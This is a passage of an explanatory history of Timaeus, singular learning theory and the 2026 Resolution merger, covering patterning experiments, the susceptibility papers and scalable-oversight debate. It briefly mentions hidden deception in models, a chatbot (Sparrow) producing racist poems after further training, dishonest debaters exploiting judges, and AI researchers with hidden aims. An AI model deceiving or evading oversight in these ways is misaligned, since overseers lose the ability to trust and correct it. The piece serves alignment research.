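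A harder experiment used strings of brackets. A network had to say whether each string was properly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out all strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested. A network could therefore get a perfect score by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets, and only the omitted strings would show which rule it had learned. Wang and Murfet compared susceptibilities in networks that had learned to check nesting and networks that had learned to count. They then added strings that both rules classify in the same way but that should make one rule more complex to implement, as measured by its LLC.

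They trained 100 networks on each version of the data. With the original data, average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310, so most networks had learned to count. Strings that were "almost nested" raised the LLC of the nesting rule, as intended, and all 100 networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Strings that were "almost equal" in their numbers of brackets raised the average to 0.497. Wang and Murfet wanted this increase, but they had meant to achieve it by raising the LLC of counting. Instead, the LLC of both rules fell, and that of nesting fell further. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a theory of very small changes.

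The experiment is relevant to alignment because developers also have to choose between solutions that look identical on their data. Wang and Murfet influenced that choice without showing the networks any examples where the rules disagree. But they needed networks that had already learned each rule, and the omitted strings to tell those networks apart. A developer worried about hidden deception would not normally have one model known to be honest and another known to be deceptive. It was also easier to push every network towards the wrong rule than to produce the right one reliably.

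The bracket networks are also relevant to an older dispute about whether λ explains generalisation. In its first progress report, Timaeus pointed readers to a criticism of SLT by the researcher Joar Skalse and the long discussion beneath it. The basic difficulty is that a preference for simple solutions helps only if the intended solution is simple in the relevant sense. Most networks trained on the original brackets learned to count, so their preference, whatever it is, did not lead them to the intended rule. Murfet has rejected one common account of that preference, that networks favour solutions with short descriptions. He argued that the link between short descriptions and high posterior probability holds for regular models, and that intuitions from those models often mislead people about neural networks. He said he did not know what the true preference was, but guessed that it was more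 interesting than description length. This gives researchers a reason to study λ but does not yet explain why networks do well on new data.

### Theory without SGD, and programs with known structure

By 2026 Murfet was also working with Chris Elliott of Timaeus to make the mathematics behind the new tools more rigorous. Their paper *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026) gives a single definition that covers several earlier methods. If the measurement φ is the loss on another example, the susceptibility shows how one training example influences the model's prediction of another. If φ belongs to a component, the susceptibility connects that component with patterns in the data. In a companion paper, *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), they proved that their estimators approach the true susceptibilities as the amount of data grows.

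The proof is about a Bayesian posterior, so it does not show how Bayesian learning relates to ordinary training. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. They add to that support with their own experiments, in which they calculated the interventions from a posterior and the predicted effects mostly appeared under SGD. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a paper from outside Timaeus, identifies what susceptibilities leave unmeasured. Susceptibilities describe a posterior around the current parameters, whereas the paper's experiments measure what a network does when training continues. Repeated continuations also show how much the response varies by chance, which the susceptibility framework does not address. This variation matters for patterning because a developer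 trains a large model once and needs that one run to turn out as predicted.

Murfet's other theoretical project returns to his old question of what happens to programs when a machine learns them from data. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows a table of rules. These tables are discrete, so one cannot move gradually from one program to another. *Programs as Singularities* places the programs in a continuous space of noisy machines, whose rules can be partly random. Each program is then a point in a loss landscape, and researchers can study the geometry around it as they would for a neural network.

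*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies susceptibilities in this setting. Its machines accept or reject an input, and every machine that gives the specified answers has zero loss. Several machines can give the same answers through different internal steps. Researchers know these steps exactly, which they don't for a language model, so they can check whether the local geometry reflects them, and the paper establishes cases in which it does. This directly supports structural Bayesianism, but only for small programs that people can already read.

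### The missing safety result

In February 2025 Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in current frontier models within six to twelve months. It was working on two projects with the UK AI Security Institute and planned to finish both by April. The first was about whether SLT could be used to distinguish test scores that reflect memorised answers from scores that reflect real ability. The second was about how far a model's weights can be compressed, which matters because smaller files are easier to steal. Einar Urdshals, Lau, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet released a paper on compressibility and the LLC that October.

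Neither project would by itself make a model safer, and near the end of the twelve months the research on data had not been applied to frontier models. In January 2026 Wang and Murfet were patterning models of 3 million parameters or fewer. They wrote that estimating susceptibilities took a lot of computation and that the connection between their measurements and safety properties needed further study. The studies of stages, clusters, brackets and Turing machines do not test a deployed model's safety either. It would be convincing if susceptibilities helped researchers choose safety training that works in unfamiliar situations where ordinary safety training fails.

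## The merger into Resolution, 2026

### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to launch a new nonprofit, Sequent. Its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who had held the same post at AISI. Irving had earlier worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and helped establish the practice of training language models on human ratings. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI's Alignment Team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Resolution's launch post does not list Gietelink Oldenziel, whose emails had first drawn Murfet towards alignment, as a member of the founding team.

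The two groups already knew each other from their joint projects and AISI's funding of Timaeus. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that he left AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States.

Sequent kept its name for two weeks. The founders then discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification start-up under the same name about a month before them. They chose Resolution instead. The organisation gave two explanations for the new name, the resolution algorithm, which is a method of generating proofs in logic, and resolution of singularities, which Watanabe uses in SLT.

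In July Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The full amount is about a hundred times what the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, awarded Timaeus in January 2025. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Simplify's *Resolution*, a page on a jobs site, dates the announcement to 9 July, so the talks must have begun by late May, before the public launch.

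The founders planned to spend the money on researchers and computing, but not on large training runs. They offered salaries well above those at nonprofits and universities, whereas Timaeus had at first paid below the usual rates. Coefficient Giving was initially the only funder, but the founders hoped to raise larger sums from several sources once they had shown that partly automated research worked.

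By August Resolution had almost 30 staff, according to an advertisement for a chief operating officer in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had about 20 people that spring, so its staff may have made up a large part of the new organisation. The founders aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

### Why the founders wanted a large organisation

The founders wanted reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to situations nobody can control. Murfet worried that safety training creates only shallow patterns, which might not carry over. Irving had seen good behaviour fail to carry over at DeepMind in about 2022, when his team trained a chatbot, Sparrow, to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote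 racist poems.

Irving suspects that something similar could happen when AI systems pass human ability, because all of developers' evidence comes from weaker systems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a much weaker model and that more capable ones should generalise better. Irving accepted that they may, but thought developers were relying too heavily on better generalisation.

Murfet lists the launch post among his own on the Alignment Forum, so its argument is his as well as Irving's. The argument starts from the fact that no small nonprofit working on alignment theory had changed how developers train frontier models. The founders thought this would be immensely difficult to do within two or three years, which Irving considers the most likely time for superintelligence to arrive. On Timaeus's schedule of two years or more from early 2025, robust alignment methods might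 have come too late even if the research succeeded.

The founders hoped to speed up the research by having AI systems do much of it. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and could run experiments. AI had also begun to produce new mathematics. The founders' main example was the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof and AI systems do best where they can verify their answers. The founders also wanted to test each theory by experiment, which gives a second chance to catch mistakes.

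All of this takes engineers and a lot of computing power. It may also take good security, since developers might refuse to share their most advanced models with an outside group that could not protect them. A large organisation can spread these costs over many projects. Timaeus could hardly have paid them alone with its short-term grants.

The founders could have had money, computing power and models at an AI company. They stayed independent partly because their research might turn up mostly obstacles to alignment, and they thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside. They also believed that safety work at the companies had narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches, and that urgent tasks would draw them into the same work. Irving says the companies neglect theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long, though he accepts that the companies may turn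 out to be right.

### What SLT and oversight might give each other

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge AI systems whose work is too difficult to judge unaided. Irving helped to develop one form of it, called debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best way to win.

Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued over physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. Dishonest debaters could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find its error. An honest opponent could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere. Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and that every other form of scalable oversight could have the same problem.

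Even if honest players should win a debate, a network trained on it might settle on some other strategy and never reach the honest one. Whether it does depends on which solutions networks favour as they learn, which Timaeus had used SLT to study. The founders therefore expected SLT to provide the "knobs" for training a model, by showing when an intervention would have the most influence. They expected scalable oversight to provide the settings, meaning the behaviour that developers should aim for.

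Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets is a small example of why both are necessary. They knew from the start which rule was correct, but if a system does work that nobody can easily check, someone would have to supply that knowledge another way.

The two approaches fit together, but each is far from ready. Wang and Murfet had tried patterning only on very small models. Irving says nobody can yet prove that an oversight method would work even in a simple mathematical model of superintelligence.

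The founders had similar hopes for other combinations. Irving lists Resolution's initial research areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the study of how a model's character traits vary together. Research on personas might also help identify the knobs, and game theory might show which strategies a debate rewards. Partial success in one area could then make up for partial failure in another.

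The founders merged so that they could share ideas faster. Timaeus and AISI had already shared ideas as separate organisations, but if groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only about six rounds. The argument is much weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because a looser arrangement would then lose little and would keep more independent groups going.

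### Doubts about the plan

The founders wrote that all of their bets could fail, and that they knew of none that was highly likely to succeed alone. Having several bets helps most if they fail for different reasons. For illustration, if each of the six areas had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. But several of Resolution's areas could fail for the same reason. All of them need results before superintelligence arrives and rely to some extent on automated research, and most would need AI companies to adopt what they find.

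The founders worried about automating research even if the AI systems doing it had no hidden aims. Researchers have to decide which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running, and the founders thought the best people were still better at this than any model. They suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. An AI system could produce a lot of plausible work from a poor definition, and such a mistake is hard to catch.

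SLT is especially exposed to this danger, because a computer could verify every step in the proof of a theorem about the Bayesian posterior without showing that the theorem applies to SGD. The founders accept that their proofs will concern simplified settings, so even a formal proof will leave some questions to be tested by experiment.

Resolution might also weaken the groups around it. Experienced researchers are scarce, and the founders admitted that they might compete with new organisations for them. They did not plan to recruit researchers who still needed a lot of mentoring, and thought this might reduce opportunities for such people. Timaeus, by contrast, had grown with the help of Murfet's doctoral students and research assistants. To limit the harm, the founders set aside a small part of the base grant for research elsewhere and for infrastructure shared across the field. Unlike Timaeus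 in 2023, they also intended to publish openly by default, after checking whether the work could be misused.

Some of the sharpest reservations come from Jeremy Gillen, a researcher who joined Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he introduced a group that also includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They continue a line of work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that looks for new theory to understand minds. Gillen had worried that efforts to automate alignment research might make AI more capable in general and so leave less time. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he did not want the group's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution did.

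Gillen also thinks that most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it. This is a problem for the founders' argument, because having less time strengthens their case for a merger but makes it less likely that new theory will mature and reach the companies. Irving would also like more time, and told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now.

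Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher long associated with MIRI, raised a more basic objection when he debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. He said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*, an edited record of the debate). Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, combining Timaeus with part of AISI could not have solved the problem, although Resolution might still find evidence of how hard it is.

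### Murfet and Timaeus after the merger

Timaeus had existed to work on SLT, but at Resolution SLT became one part of learning theory, which also includes other theories of deep learning. The plan was for a handful of research directors to run their own areas, with wide freedom over hiring and research direction, and to report to Irving.

The launch post presents Irving and Murfet as the initial senior scientific leaders. It gives Murfet's title at Timaeus, Head of Research, but none at Resolution. Judging only from his past work, he would be an obvious choice to direct learning theory. Garrabrant, whose research Murfet once thought was far from statistical learning theory, is now also at Resolution.

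Besides the founders, researchers from Timaeus and AISI's Alignment Team joined Resolution. One of those from AISI was David Africa, who works on the character and motivations of AI systems, according to MATS's *David Demitri Africa*.

The Timaeus name remained in use for a while. In July 2026 the organisation's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed new models that Einar Urdshals had uploaded in the previous few days. He had earlier worked with Murfet on compressibility and the LLC. The file names suggest that he was training language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Most of the experiments on stages and susceptibilities had used much smaller models that learned by predicting text.

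It is less clear what happened to Timaeus as a legal entity. The advertisement in Astral Codex Ten describes the merger as complete within Resolution's first couple of months. Simplify instead reports that Timaeus changed its name to Resolution in October 2026. It calls the organisation Timaeus Research Inc., the company for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended funding in 2025. If Simplify is correct, the company may have survived under a new name. But Simplify also puts the launch in May, and its copy of the grant announcement replaces almost every "we" with "Timaeus Research Inc." The text looks software-generated and is weak evidence for what happened to the company.
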